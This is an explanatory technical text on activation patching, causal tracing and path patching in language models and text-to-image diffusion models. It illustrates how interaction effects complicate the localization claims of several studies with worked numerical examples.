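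Vig and colleagues also compared the joint effect of patching many components at once with the sum of their separate effects. For attention heads, the two differed by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. For the neurons of GPT2-small, the separate effects summed to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. They conclude that the neurons amplify one another's effects.

Part of that gap may come from the outcome measure. If two neurons each triple the ratio, each has an effect of 2 alone and together they have an effect of 8, although their effects on the logarithm of the ratio add. The logarithm of 1 + 112.3 is about 4.7, which is not far from 4.0. This comparison is rough because 112.3 is an average over many prompts, but it shows that the size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure the outcome.

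### Causal tracing of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, designed the procedure that researchers later copied for text-to-image models. They wanted to know where a language model retrieves a fact, such as the city in which the Space Needle stands. Their procedure, causal tracing, has three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model receives the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the right continuation is "Seattle". The experimenter stores the hidden state, a vector of activations, for every token after every layer.
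2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", before they enter the first layer. The model then usually gives a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but replaces the hidden state of one token at one layer with its clean value. The later layers compute from there without further interference.

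With P for the probability of "Seattle", the effects are

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)
indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of the places where a clean state helps most.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL could complete correctly. For each prompt, they drew ten samples of noise, with a standard deviation three times that of the token vectors. The corruption lowered the average probability of the right answer from about 27% to about 8.5%, a reported total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single layer-15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points on average. States at the prompt's last token also had large effects in the final layers, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from that token's final state.

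Each layer adds its output to the state it receives, so the state after layer 15 still contains much of what was in the state after layer 14. Restoring either one brings back much of the same information, and the effects of neighbouring layers can add up to more than the total. The 8.7 points for layer 15 are therefore not that layer's share of the 18.6-point total.

To find out which part of a layer mattered, Meng and colleagues separately restored the outputs of attention and of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside each layer that processes each token independently. Restoring the output of one MLP or one attention layer generally had a negligible effect, so they restored MLP or attention outputs across ten successive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for the MLPs and 1.6 points for attention, but it doesn't show which of the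 ten layers mattered.

In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a clean hidden state but froze that token's later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention outputs in the same way did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the answer depends on how the middle MLPs process the early states. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that these MLPs store facts about the subject, then tested this by editing an MLP's weights.

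Some cases differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the important computation took place at the first word, "Windows", and the last word had little effect. The method also requires strong corruption. With much weaker noise, the total effect was so small that the indirect effects were hard to distinguish.

### Restoring and removing

Causal tracing copies a clean activation into a corrupted run. The reverse method copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to see how much of the behaviour disappears. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the first method denoising and the second noising. Denoising finds activations that are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising finds those that are necessary to maintain it. Whether an activation is sufficient or necessary depends on the state of the rest of the network. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library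 for studying the models that score a language model's answers, offers both methods and uses noising by default.

The two methods can give different results for the same component. Suppose that the strength of a feature in an image, such as the redness of a ball, is

Y = 2A + B + 3AB

where A and B are the activations of two components. Both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. There are four possible combinations:

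| A | B | Y | How to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Corrupted run |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Restore A in the corrupted run, or remove B from the clean run |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Restore B in the corrupted run, or remove A from the clean run |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | Clean run |

The total effect is 6. Restoring A alone raises Y by 2 and restoring B alone raises it by 1, which adds up to 3. Removing A alone from the clean run lowers Y by 5, from 6 to 1, and removing B alone lowers it by 4, which adds up to 9.

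Both sums are wrong because of the interaction term, 3AB, which contributes to Y only when both components are active. When only one component is restored in a corrupted run, this term stays at zero, so the sum of the two gains omits it and is 3 too low. Removing either component from a clean run eliminates the term, so the sum of the two drops in Y counts it twice and is 3 too high.

Restoring one component and removing the other gives the right total. Restoring A raises the result by 2 and removing B lowers it by 4, for a total of 6. Restoring B and removing A gives 1 + 5, which is also 6. This is Pearl's relation again. If A is the mediator and B stands for the rest of the network, then 2 is the indirect effect through A, and −4 is the direct effect of the reverse change with A held at its clean value. The first pair of measurements assigns the whole interaction to B and the second assigns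 it to A, and we can't determine from the total which is right. Vaidvanathan and Arbour examined this problem for real patching experiments in 2026.

An interaction can also be negative. Suppose that Y = 2A + 2B − 2AB, so that either component alone produces the total effect of 2. Restoring one component raises Y from 0 to 2, but removing one leaves Y at 2 because the other is still present. An experimenter who only removes components would conclude that neither matters. In the opposite case, where Y = 2AB, restoring one component leaves Y at 0 and removing one lowers Y from 2 to 0, so an experimenter who only restores components would miss both.

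Testing every component in both directions takes many runs. A cheaper method, attribution patching, uses the gradient, which measures how fast the outcome changes as an activation changes. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass in total, instead of a separate forward pass for each substitution. For restoration the estimate is

effect of restoring a ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂Y/∂a

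with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. In the first example, ∂Y/∂A = 2 + 3B. This equals 2 in the corrupted run and 5 in the clean run, the same numbers as for restoring and removing A. The match is exact because Y changes along a straight line when only A changes. In a real network the effect of an activation can level off or reverse, and the estimate may then be wrong. Even when it is accurate, it estimates the effect of changing one component and leaves the same ambiguity about interactions.

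### Path patching

When an experimenter patches a component, the change reaches every later component that uses its output. Path patching restricts the change to a chosen route. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced it to study how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". To measure how one attention head, the sender, affects a later component, the receiver, the procedure is:

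1. Run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one, and store the activations of both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output from the altered run. Freeze all other attention heads at their original values, and record what the receiver would now compute.
3. Run the original sentence once more, with the recorded activation in the receiver and no other patch.

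The freezing in the second step excludes routes through a third attention head, but routes through MLPs still count because the MLPs are free to change. The change in the final output then measures the importance of the route from sender to receiver.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes between input and output. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, where each layer adds its output to its input:

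A(x) = f₀(x) + x
G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x)

Written out in full, the network uses x in four places, one for each route:

G = f₁( f₀(x₃) + x₂ ) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four places have the same input, this is the original network. To test whether the second layer uses the first layer's output, one gives x₃ the value from a different input and leaves the other three unchanged.

Suppose that f₀(x) = 2x, f₁(a) = a², the original input is 1 and the other input is 0. The unaltered output is (2 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 12. Patching the first layer's output everywhere gives (0 + 1)² + 0 + 1 = 2, a drop of 10. Patching only x₃ gives (0 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 4, a drop of 8. Patching only x₁ gives 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, a drop of 2. Ordinary patching shows that the first layer matters, and path patching also shows that most of its effect goes through the second layer. The drops of 8 and 2 add up to 10 because the final step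 adds the two routes, but routes that meet inside f₁ can interact, just as components can.

The idea goes back to Pearl, who also defined effects along a chosen set of paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used it to test complete explanations. The researcher names the paths that are supposed to matter, and all the other paths receive a different input. If the explanation is right, the output should stay the same. Their score is

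proportion explained = (1 − unexplained effect / total effect) × 100%

where the unexplained effect is the average change in the output when the supposedly unimportant paths receive the other input, and the total effect is the change when all the paths under study do.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied path patching to induction heads, attention heads that help a model repeat earlier text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", such a head raises the probability of "athan". In the usual explanation, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the token that came before it. The induction head then looks for a token whose predecessor matches the current one and copies it. In a two-layer model, the attention patterns fitted this explanation, but it left out most of what the heads do. When the team kept only the paths that the explanation requires, those paths explained 28.2%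 of the effect. Including more paths through which first-layer heads pass on information about nearby tokens raised this to 48.6%.

### Choosing the corruption and the outcome measure

The outcome of a patching experiment also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares two methods. One adds random noise, as Meng and colleagues did. The other replaces the key words with similar ones that have the same number of tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", so that the corrupted prompt is still an ordinary sentence.

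Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word replacement by repeating the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect at the subject's last token peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was much less visible with word replacement. When they varied the number of restored layers, the noise peaks were two to five times as high as the word-replacement peaks. This weakens but does not refute the case for a sharply localized site of factual recall. In some arithmetic tasks on another model, word replacement gave the sharper result.

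They suspect that noise takes the model off-distribution, and found some evidence of this in the task with John and Mary. One attention head in the first layer detects that a name has occurred twice, which helps the model choose the other name. In the noise experiments, this head appeared to harm performance because, as its attention pattern showed, noise on the second "John" had largely stopped it from detecting the repetition. This false result did not occur with word replacement.

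Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend word replacement, although it can only reveal components that respond differently to the two prompts. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so a component that recognises landmarks may have nearly the same activation in both runs, and patching it would then change little. The experiment therefore shows only what makes the model output "Paris" instead of "Rome".

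For the outcome measure, they recommend the logit difference. A logit is the score that the model gives to a possible next token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the normalised effect of a patch is

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

The normalized effect is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result. With a logit difference of 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is 3/6 = 0.5.

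Measuring effects by probability can hide components that lower the score of the right answer. If the corrupted run already gives the right answer, "Paris", a probability of 1%, such a component can reduce it by at most one percentage point, which is easy to overlook next to gains of 10 or 20 points. The logit difference has no such floor, but image models have no direct equivalent of it.

Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several neighbouring layers together gave a more pronounced peak than adding up the effects of restoring each layer separately. As in the example with A and B, the sum leaves out interactions between the layers that joint restoration includes.

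### What later work changed about factual recall

The 2022 account suggested that facts are stored in a fairly compact location. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to retrieve facts.

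One of their prompts was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". They first copied the name's activations at one layer into all later layers, and found the earliest layer for which the answer stayed correct. After that layer, the model needs no further processing of the name. They then tried to skip earlier layers by feeding the name's initial vector directly into a later layer and filling the skipped layers with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. They kept the longest jump that still gave "German" and continued from there. The result is a path from which no layer can be removed without losing the answer, though a shorter path might exist.

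For most facts, the path ended in the early or middle layers, which agrees with the earlier work. But the path usually contained several layers, often with gaps between them, so neither a single layer nor a continuous band was responsible. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into deeper layers, they found at least one alternative path for most facts, and these alternatives were longer and deeper than the first.

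This redundancy resembles the example in which either A or B can produce the full effect, so removing one layer may understate that layer's role. The model may not use the alternative paths in ordinary operation. The search gives a layer input that it would not normally receive, from a much earlier layer, so a successful path shows that the model's weights can retrieve the fact this way, but not that they do so without intervention.

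## Causal tracing in text-to-image diffusion models, 2023 to 2024

In 2023, researchers applied causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues had designed for language models, to Stable Diffusion. They wanted to know which parts of the model supply an object, a colour or a painter's style specified in the prompt. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run is more complicated in a diffusion model, because one run passes through the same layers many times.

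### The denoising loop as a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for every quantity in a computation and an arrow from each quantity to those that depend on it directly. In Stable Diffusion most of the nodes belong to the denoising network, a UNet. Its down-blocks shrink the grid of image features, a mid-block processes the smallest grid, and its up-blocks enlarge the grid again. The graph needs a separate copy of every UNet layer for every step. In outline:

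starting noise z_T → UNet at step T → z_{T−1} → UNet at step T−1 → … → z_0 → image

prompt → text encoder → text embedding → every cross-attention layer at every step

Here z_t is the latent image (the compressed grid that the model is denoising) at step t. The text embedding is the list of token vectors that the text encoder produces.

Each step passes only the latent image to the next, but through it a change at one step can affect every later activation. Suppose a UNet has 70 layers in a single chain and runs for 50 steps. A change to the tenth layer at the first step can affect the 60 layers after it and all 49 × 70 = 3,430 layer activations in the remaining steps. Restoring one layer for the whole run therefore involves 50 interventions, and the later ones act on an image that the earlier ones have already changed.

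The graph also shows that a copied activation may contain information about the partly generated image. If the clean and corrupted runs start from the same noise, only their text differs at the first step, but after that their latent images differ too. Near the end of a clean run with the prompt "an apple", the latent image that the UNet receives at each step already shows a nearly finished apple. An activation copied from one of these steps may carry information about that apple into another run, whether or not the layer it came from helped to generate the apple.

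### Tracing attributes through the UNet

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used captions generated from templates to trace the attributes of objects, style, colour and action in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They also wrote captions about viewpoint and the number of objects, but gave these little weight because the unmodified model often got those attributes wrong, which left nothing correct in the clean image to restore.

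Their procedure for the UNet follows the three runs of causal tracing. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the word embedding of the attribute, such as "Van Gogh" in "airplane in the style of van gogh". In the restored run, they replaced the activation of one UNet layer with its clean activation at every step, and repeated this run for each of 70 layers. These were 16 cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters; 16 self-attention layers, in which image positions exchange information; 16 feed-forward layers, which process each position separately; and 22 ResNet layers, which combine neighbouring positions.

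Guidance can change the size of a restoration's effect. Basu and colleagues' equation for the restored run marks both predictions, with and without the prompt, as restored. If a restoration shifts both equally, the guided prediction shifts by the same amount, but if it shifts only the prediction with the prompt, guidance multiplies the shift. Two layers that have the same effect on the UNet's prediction with the prompt can therefore have very different effects on the image.

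#### Scoring the restored images

The effect of restoring a layer is

effect = CLIP-Score(restored image, caption) − CLIP-Score(corrupted image, caption)

In an earlier version, Basu and colleagues took the absolute value of this difference, which would give a layer a higher score for making the image fit the caption less well. If the corrupted image scores 0.22, a layer that lowers the score to 0.20 has an absolute effect of 0.02 and ranks above a layer that raises it to 0.23. The version published in 2024 keeps the sign. Basu and colleagues ranked layers by the score of the restored image alone, which gives the same order as the signed effect because all layers share the same corrupted image for a given caption.

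Basu and colleagues needed a CLIP-Score threshold to separate causal layers from non-causal ones. They report that restored images that matched the caption scored only slightly higher than those that did not. This may be partly because the score covers the whole caption, so a picture of an airplane in an ordinary photographic style still fits half of "airplane in the style of van gogh". They therefore asked people to judge, for ten captions per attribute, whether each restored image was faithful to its caption. They kept the layers that passed for all ten captions, averaged each layer's CLIP-Score, and used the lowest average as the threshold for the much larger set of captions.

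This ties the automatic score to human judgment, but it reduces a continuous effect to a yes-or-no result. If the threshold is 0.26 and the corrupted images score 0.20, a layer that raises the score to 0.255 counts as non-causal even though it closes most of the gap.

#### What the UNet experiment found

Layers above the threshold turned up in many parts of the UNet, most densely in the up-blocks, and the set of layers differed from one attribute to another. Basu and colleagues give these examples:

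| Attribute | Captions | Example caption | Restoring this layer brought the attribute back | Restoring this layer did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 168 | a photo of a vase in the kitchen | A ResNet layer in the second down-block | The first cross-attention layer |
| Style | 560 | airplane in the style of van gogh | The first self-attention layer | A cross-attention layer in the third down-block |
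| Colour | 560 | a black bag | A feed-forward layer in the second down-block | The feed-forward layer in the mid-block |
| Action | 56 | a giraffe eating | The cross-attention layer in the mid-block | A cross-attention layer in the third down-block |

They concluded that the UNet distributes its knowledge of visual attributes over many layers, whereas Meng and colleagues had found facts in GPT concentrated in a few neighbouring layers. They also reported, to their surprise, that the cross-attention layers are "not causally important". But restoring the mid-block's cross-attention layer did bring back the action, so this claim does not hold for every attribute.

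The result for style shows why it is risky to conclude that these layers store knowledge. Basu and colleagues write that the first self-attention layer stores knowledge about style, but this layer comes before the first cross-attention layer, so within any one step it has received nothing from the prompt. At the first step, its activation is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, provided that both start from the same noise, and restoring it changes nothing. At later steps, the two activations differ only because the clean latent image has already begun to look like a Van Gogh. If restoring this layer brings the style back, the copied activations must carry the style over from that partly formed image, and the layer itself need not store anything about Van Gogh.

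A further test by Basu and colleagues supports the same reading. They restored a ResNet layer in the second down-block and replaced the entire text embedding with noise at every later cross-attention layer. The right objects still appeared in the example images. They take this to show that certain activations can bypass the prompt completely. The result shows that the copied activations contain enough information to draw the object. In an ordinary run, however, the word "apple" can affect the picture only through cross-attention, and the test does not identify which cross-attention layers supplied that information.

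### A single causal state in the text encoder

Tracing the text encoder is simpler because it runs only once, before the denoising loop starts. The CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP. Basu and colleagues corrupted the subject as before, restored the output of one of these 24 layers at one token, and ran the remaining layers. The UNet then used the resulting text embedding at every denoising step.

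For all four attributes, restoration worked only in the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject, such as "Gogh" in "Van Gogh". Restoring the same layer also worked in Stable Diffusion v2-1, which has a larger CLIP text encoder, although the evidence there consists of example images. Basu and colleagues then built DiffQuickFix, an editing method that changes only this layer.

There are at least two possible explanations for such a sharp result. The first layer may hold most of the encoder's information about the subject, or the noise may already have spread to other tokens by the later layers. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) points out that each token in this encoder receives information only from earlier tokens. The last subject token is therefore the first place where the encoder can combine the whole name, and the tokens after it can receive the name from there.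 If this token is restored in the first layer, later tokens can still receive a mostly clean version in the layers that follow. After several layers, they have already taken in the noise, and restoring the subject token no longer removes it from them. Restoring one layer at a time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In 2024, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues repeated the tracing on two newer models, SD-XL and DeepFloyd, and found no single causal state in their text encoders. SD-XL is a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, and DeepFloyd uses the T5 text encoder instead of CLIP. So the 2023 result holds for particular CLIP encoders but not for text-to-image models in general.

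The design of the newer encoders may explain this. SD-XL has two text encoders, and restoring a clean activation in one leaves the noise in the other. In T5, each token can attend to tokens on both sides, so the first layer spreads the noise to the words before the subject as well as those after it. In either case, restoring one token in one layer leaves more of the corruption in place than it did in Stable Diffusion v1.4.

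### LocoGen

Without a single state to work with, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues turned to the cross-attention layers of the UNet. Their method, LocoGen, needs no corrupted run. It gives most of the cross-attention layers the original prompt and a few adjacent ones a different prompt, then checks whether the attribute is still in the picture. As an algorithm:

1. Choose a prompt c that names the attribute, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and a prompt c′ that leaves it out, such as "a painting of a house".
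2. Number the UNet's cross-attention layers from 1 to L in the order in which they run, and start with m = 1.
3. For each j from 1 to L − m + 1, use the same starting noise to generate an image in which layers j to j + m − 1 take their keys and values from c′. All other cross-attention layers take theirs from c.
4. If the attribute has disappeared from one of these images, stop and report m and j.
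5. Otherwise, raise m by 1 and return to step 3.

The queries still come from the image, so the altered layers continue to respond to whatever the UNet has drawn so far.

LocoGen keeps its search short by testing only blocks of adjacent layers. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, which form 16 blocks of one layer, 15 of two and 14 of three, so a search up to m = 3 takes 45 images per prompt and seed. Testing every possible set of layers would take 65,535. However, LocoGen can miss a pair of distant layers that control an attribute together. It would find them only if m were large enough for one block to cover both, and that block would also include all the layers between them.

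Basu, Rezaei and colleagues found that a small fraction of the UNet's layers controls an attribute, a much more localized result than the 2023 tracing had given. They used these layers in a second editing method, LocoEdit. DeepFloyd was the exception because the layers that controlled an attribute varied with the prompt.

That exception limits what one can say about the model. The claim that three layers control Van Gogh's style describes the network only if the same layers control it in every prompt. If the layers change with the prompt, the claim applies only to the prompt tested. Averaging over prompts could also hide the control entirely. Suppose that one block removes the style for half of the prompts and another block removes it for the other half. Each block has an average success rate of 50%, so a search for a block that removes the style consistently would reject both and select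 a larger one. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) later extended the search for such locations to models whose denoising network is a transformer instead of a UNet.

### Why the two studies disagree about cross-attention

Basu and colleagues called the cross-attention layers unimportant in 2023. A year later, a team that included some of the same researchers found that a few of these layers control an attribute of the image. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) cites both studies as evidence that cross-attention brings the prompt's content into the image, without noting that they disagree.

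In the corrupted run of the 2023 study, the noise on "Van Gogh" can reach the UNet only through the cross-attention layers, and it removes the style from the picture. These layers must therefore carry the style as a group. The study tested whether one of them could restore it alone.

All 16 cross-attention layers receive the same text embedding. When one layer is restored in the 2023 experiment, the other 15 still supply noise in place of "Van Gogh" at every step, so only one layer has clean information about the subject. In LocoGen, most layers have clean information, since with m = 2, two layers receive the altered prompt and the other 14 receive the original.

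Both results can be right, for example if three cross-attention layers each contribute 1 unit of Van Gogh's style and the style becomes visible when the total is at least 2.

| Layers with the clean text | Total | Style visible? | How to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Yes | Clean run |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Alter one layer in the clean run |
| 1 | 1 | No | Alter two layers in the clean run, or restore one in the corrupted run |
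| 0 | 0 | No | Corrupted run |

Restoring any single layer in the corrupted run does not bring the style back, so this test alone would suggest that all three are unimportant. Altering a single layer in the clean run also has no effect on the style. Altering two adjacent layers removes it, so LocoGen would return m = 2. The same kind of interaction makes restoring and removing give different results in language models, but diffusion models add the difficulty that every cross-attention layer receives the prompt directly.

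Other differences between the experiments probably contributed. In 2023, Basu and colleagues copied whole activations. The output of a ResNet or self-attention layer can contain much of the clean picture, whereas the output of a cross-attention layer is an average of text vectors, weighted differently at each position. Their comparison may therefore favour layers that carry the picture over those that supply the text. They also corrupted the prompt with random noise, which can take the model off-distribution. LocoGen instead uses a second ordinary prompt, the kind of replacement that Zhang and Nanda recommend for language models.

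The second prompt also makes it unclear why a style disappears. Giving a block the prompt "a painting of a house" removes the information about Van Gogh, but it also adds a request for a house in no particular style. The style may disappear because the block no longer supplies it or because the new text overrides what the other layers supply. In the second case, LocoGen has found the layers where a competing prompt has the most effect, which need not be the layers that matter most for the original prompt. Testing several replacement prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

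The evidence suggests that the cross-attention layers jointly introduce the attribute into the image, that a single layer rarely restores it in a corrupted run, and that in most of the models tested, intervening on a small block of these layers can remove it. The model's knowledge of Van Gogh need not be stored in cross-attention, however, because weights in other layers may produce the brushstrokes in response to cross-attention's output.

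A third kind of experiment changes the text for all the cross-attention layers at once. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) remove one word from the prompt, keep the seed fixed, and measure how the contribution of each token changes in every attention head of Stable Diffusion. A head with a high score responds strongly to the missing word. The score alone does not show how much that response affects the final image, because the experiment does not alter the head separately.

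### Does LocoGen measure a direct effect?

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues say that LocoGen measures the "direct effect" of intermediate layers on the output. This differs from Pearl's use of the term. Let Y(c, d) be the amount of the attribute in the picture when the chosen block reads prompt d and all the other cross-attention layers read prompt c. LocoGen compares

Y(c, c′) − Y(c, c)

The change of input is the switch from c to c′, and the mediator is the text that the block reads. Everything else keeps the original prompt, while the mediator takes the value it would have under the new one. By Pearl's definitions, this is the natural indirect effect through the block. The natural direct effect would be

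Y(c′, c) − Y(c, c)

To measure it, one would give the new prompt to every cross-attention layer outside the block and leave the block with the old one.

LocoGen also does not measure the direct effect of the block's text on the image, which is the part of the effect that does not pass through other layers. The altered block changes the activations of the layers after it, which changes the predicted noise and the next latent image. At the next step, every layer processes that changed image, including the cross-attention layers that still read the original prompt.

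The difference can be large even in a tiny model. Suppose that a picture is a single number z, which starts at 0, and that the model runs for two steps. At each step a block adds u, which depends on its text, and a later layer then adds half of the current total. With the original text, u = 1:

step 1: z = 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5
step 2: z = 1.5 + 1 + 1.25 = 3.75

With the altered text, u = 0 and z stays at 0, so a LocoGen-style measurement gives a drop of 3.75. Holding the later layer at its original outputs of 0.5 and 1.25 while u = 0 isolates the direct effect and gives z = 1.75, a drop of 2. Nearly half of the measured drop came from the later layer's response to the block.

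Measuring a layer's direct effect by holding every other layer fixed would be of little use in a real UNet. Most cross-attention layers influence the image largely through later layers, so their direct effect could be close to zero even if they completely controlled the style. LocoGen's measure is more useful for finding where a change of text will alter the image. It would be more accurately called the total effect of changing the text in one block, because it includes the effects of every later layer and step that responds to the change.

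## Patching attention layers and learned features in later diffusion models, 2025 to 2026

LocoGen can give one block of a UNet a different prompt because every cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion reads the same text embedding. Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX, two later image generators, use a transformer instead of a UNet. The transformer's layers use joint attention, in which text and image positions attend to one another, and each layer updates both the text and image vectors. By the tenth layer, the vectors for "Van Gogh" differ from the text encoder's output, so an experimenter cannot switch that layer to another prompt by giving it the encoder's output for that prompt.

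### Patching cached keys and values

Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, got around this by copying from a second run of the model. They were looking for the layers that determine the words written inside an image, such as the word on a sign. Their method for SD3 is:

1. Generate an image from a target prompt, such as 'A sign that says "LOVE"', and store the text keys and values of each attention layer.
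2. Generate an image from a source prompt, such as 'A sign that says "STOP"', but overwrite the text keys and values of one layer with the stored ones.
3. Read the word in the picture, and compare the rest of the picture with the unpatched source image.
4. Repeat this for every layer.

The target run is the donor and the source run is the recipient. The queries, and the keys and values of the image positions, still come from the recipient.

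For SDXL and DeepFloyd, the team gave the target prompt directly to one layer, as LocoGen does. In SDXL, this is equivalent to patching in stored text keys and values from a donor run, because they are the fixed text embedding multiplied by the layer's weights and contain no information about the image. In SD3, the text vectors have already attended to the donor's image by the time they reach a later layer, so the stored keys and values may contain some information about that image.

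Written words are a convenient outcome because there is a right answer, much as there is for a language model's next token. The team read the words with optical character recognition (OCR). They avoided OCR systems built on image-and-language models because those tend to guess a word from the scene even when it is not there. Their main score combines precision, the share of the characters read that belong to the intended word, with recall, the share of the word's characters that were read:

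F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If a sign should say "STOP" and the software reads "SHOP", three of the four letters in each word match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. Unrelated words also share letters, so the target word gets a score above zero before any patching.

The researchers searched for the layers using 200 prompts, half describing plain signs and half describing more varied scenes, and tested the result on 600 others. They found three layers in SDXL and one in each of the other models.

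| Model | Attention layers located | Share of all parameters | Target word's score recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 3 of 70 | 0.61% | 80% |
| DeepFloyd | 1 of 22 | 0.21% | 75% |
| SD3 | 1 of 24 | 0.23% | 33% |

The last column is a normalised effect calculated from the team's F1 scores in a separate test with mixed prompts. A value of 100% means that the target word scores as high after patching as the source word did before it. SD3's figure is low because the patch removed the source word more reliably than it wrote the target word. The source word's F1 fell from 0.544 to 0.266, but the target word's rose only from 0.231 to 0.333. SD3 did much better on plain signs, where the target word reached 0.68.

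In SDXL, the team also varied the number of layers that received the target prompt:

| Layers with the target prompt | F1 for the target word | Mean squared pixel difference from the source image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.20 | 17.6 |
| 55 and 56 | 0.30 | 22.3 |
| 55 to 57 | 0.32 | 23.4 |
| All 70 | 0.34 | 66.0 |

Patching three layers produces the new word almost as well as patching all 70, and changes the picture about a third as much. Patching layer 55 alone changes the picture but hardly helps to produce the new word. Because the experiment added the layers in a fixed order, it doesn't show whether patching layer 56 alone would produce most of the improvement in the word or only helps in combination with layer 55.

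To test whether these layers respond to anything besides the quoted word, the researchers gave them mixed prompts, which changed both the word and the setting, such as a book cover instead of a sign. The new word appeared, but the setting stayed the same. In SD3, similarity to the original setting was 0.684 after the patch, compared with 0.446 for the new setting. This also suggests that the stored keys and values carried over little of the donor's image.

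The team's conclusion that less than 1% of the parameters influence the text in an image is too strong. The experiment changes which word the model writes, so it locates the layers that pass on that choice. The model also needs weights for the shapes of letters and for painting them on a surface such as a metal sign. Those weights could be anywhere in the network, and replacing one word with another doesn't reveal them because both runs use them.

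### Patching only some of the steps

Patching a layer at every denoising step shows that the layer matters but not at which steps, and it may change more of the picture than necessary. Hertz and colleagues found that the early steps determine a picture's composition, so patching during those steps can move objects unrelated to the word on the sign.

Staniszewski and colleagues tested this by leaving the first few steps unpatched. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for patching every step and the second is for skipping the first few.

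| Model | Steps left unpatched | Test prompts | Pixel difference | F1 for the target word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | First 4 of 50 | Signs | 44.8 → 43.2 | 0.34 → 0.34 |
| SDXL | First 4 of 50 | Scenes | 25.3 → 23.5 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| DeepFloyd | First 2 of 50 | Signs | 73.2 → 70.3 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| DeepFloyd | First 2 of 50 | Scenes | 57.9 → 53.5 | 0.47 → 0.48 |
| SD3 | First 2 of 28 | Signs | 74.0 → 70.9 | 0.68 → 0.53 |
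| SD3 | First 2 of 28 | Scenes | 69.2 → 63.1 | 0.39 → 0.41 |

In SDXL and DeepFloyd, starting the patch later preserved slightly more of the picture and rendered the new word just as well. The located layers therefore don't need the new word in the first steps, and any effect of patching them there was a side effect. Patching at every step could not have shown this.

The researchers report that a later start improves both the lettering and the rest of the picture, but SD3's result on plain signs contradicts this. Skipping two steps lowered F1 from 0.68 to 0.53, so those steps have a considerable effect on the word. One possible reason is that the lettering takes up much of a plain sign and is therefore part of the composition. SD3 also takes only 28 steps, so two steps are a larger share of the process than in a model that takes more.

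The experiment varies only when the patch starts. Finding out when the word is settled would also require stopping the patch early and checking whether the new word persists through the remaining steps.

### A faster search in diffusion transformers

Testing every layer or block separately takes many images. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* describes a shortcut that ranks the blocks first and intervenes afterwards. The ranking uses the attention contribution of each text token, which measures how much the token adds to an image position:

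contribution of token j at position i = ‖ Σ_h A_ij^h · v_j^h · W_o^h ‖

The sum runs over the attention heads h. A is the attention weight, v is the token's value vector, and W_o is the matrix that turns the head's output into an update of the image. The sum is more informative than the attention weight alone because a token can receive a high weight and still add little if its value vector is small.

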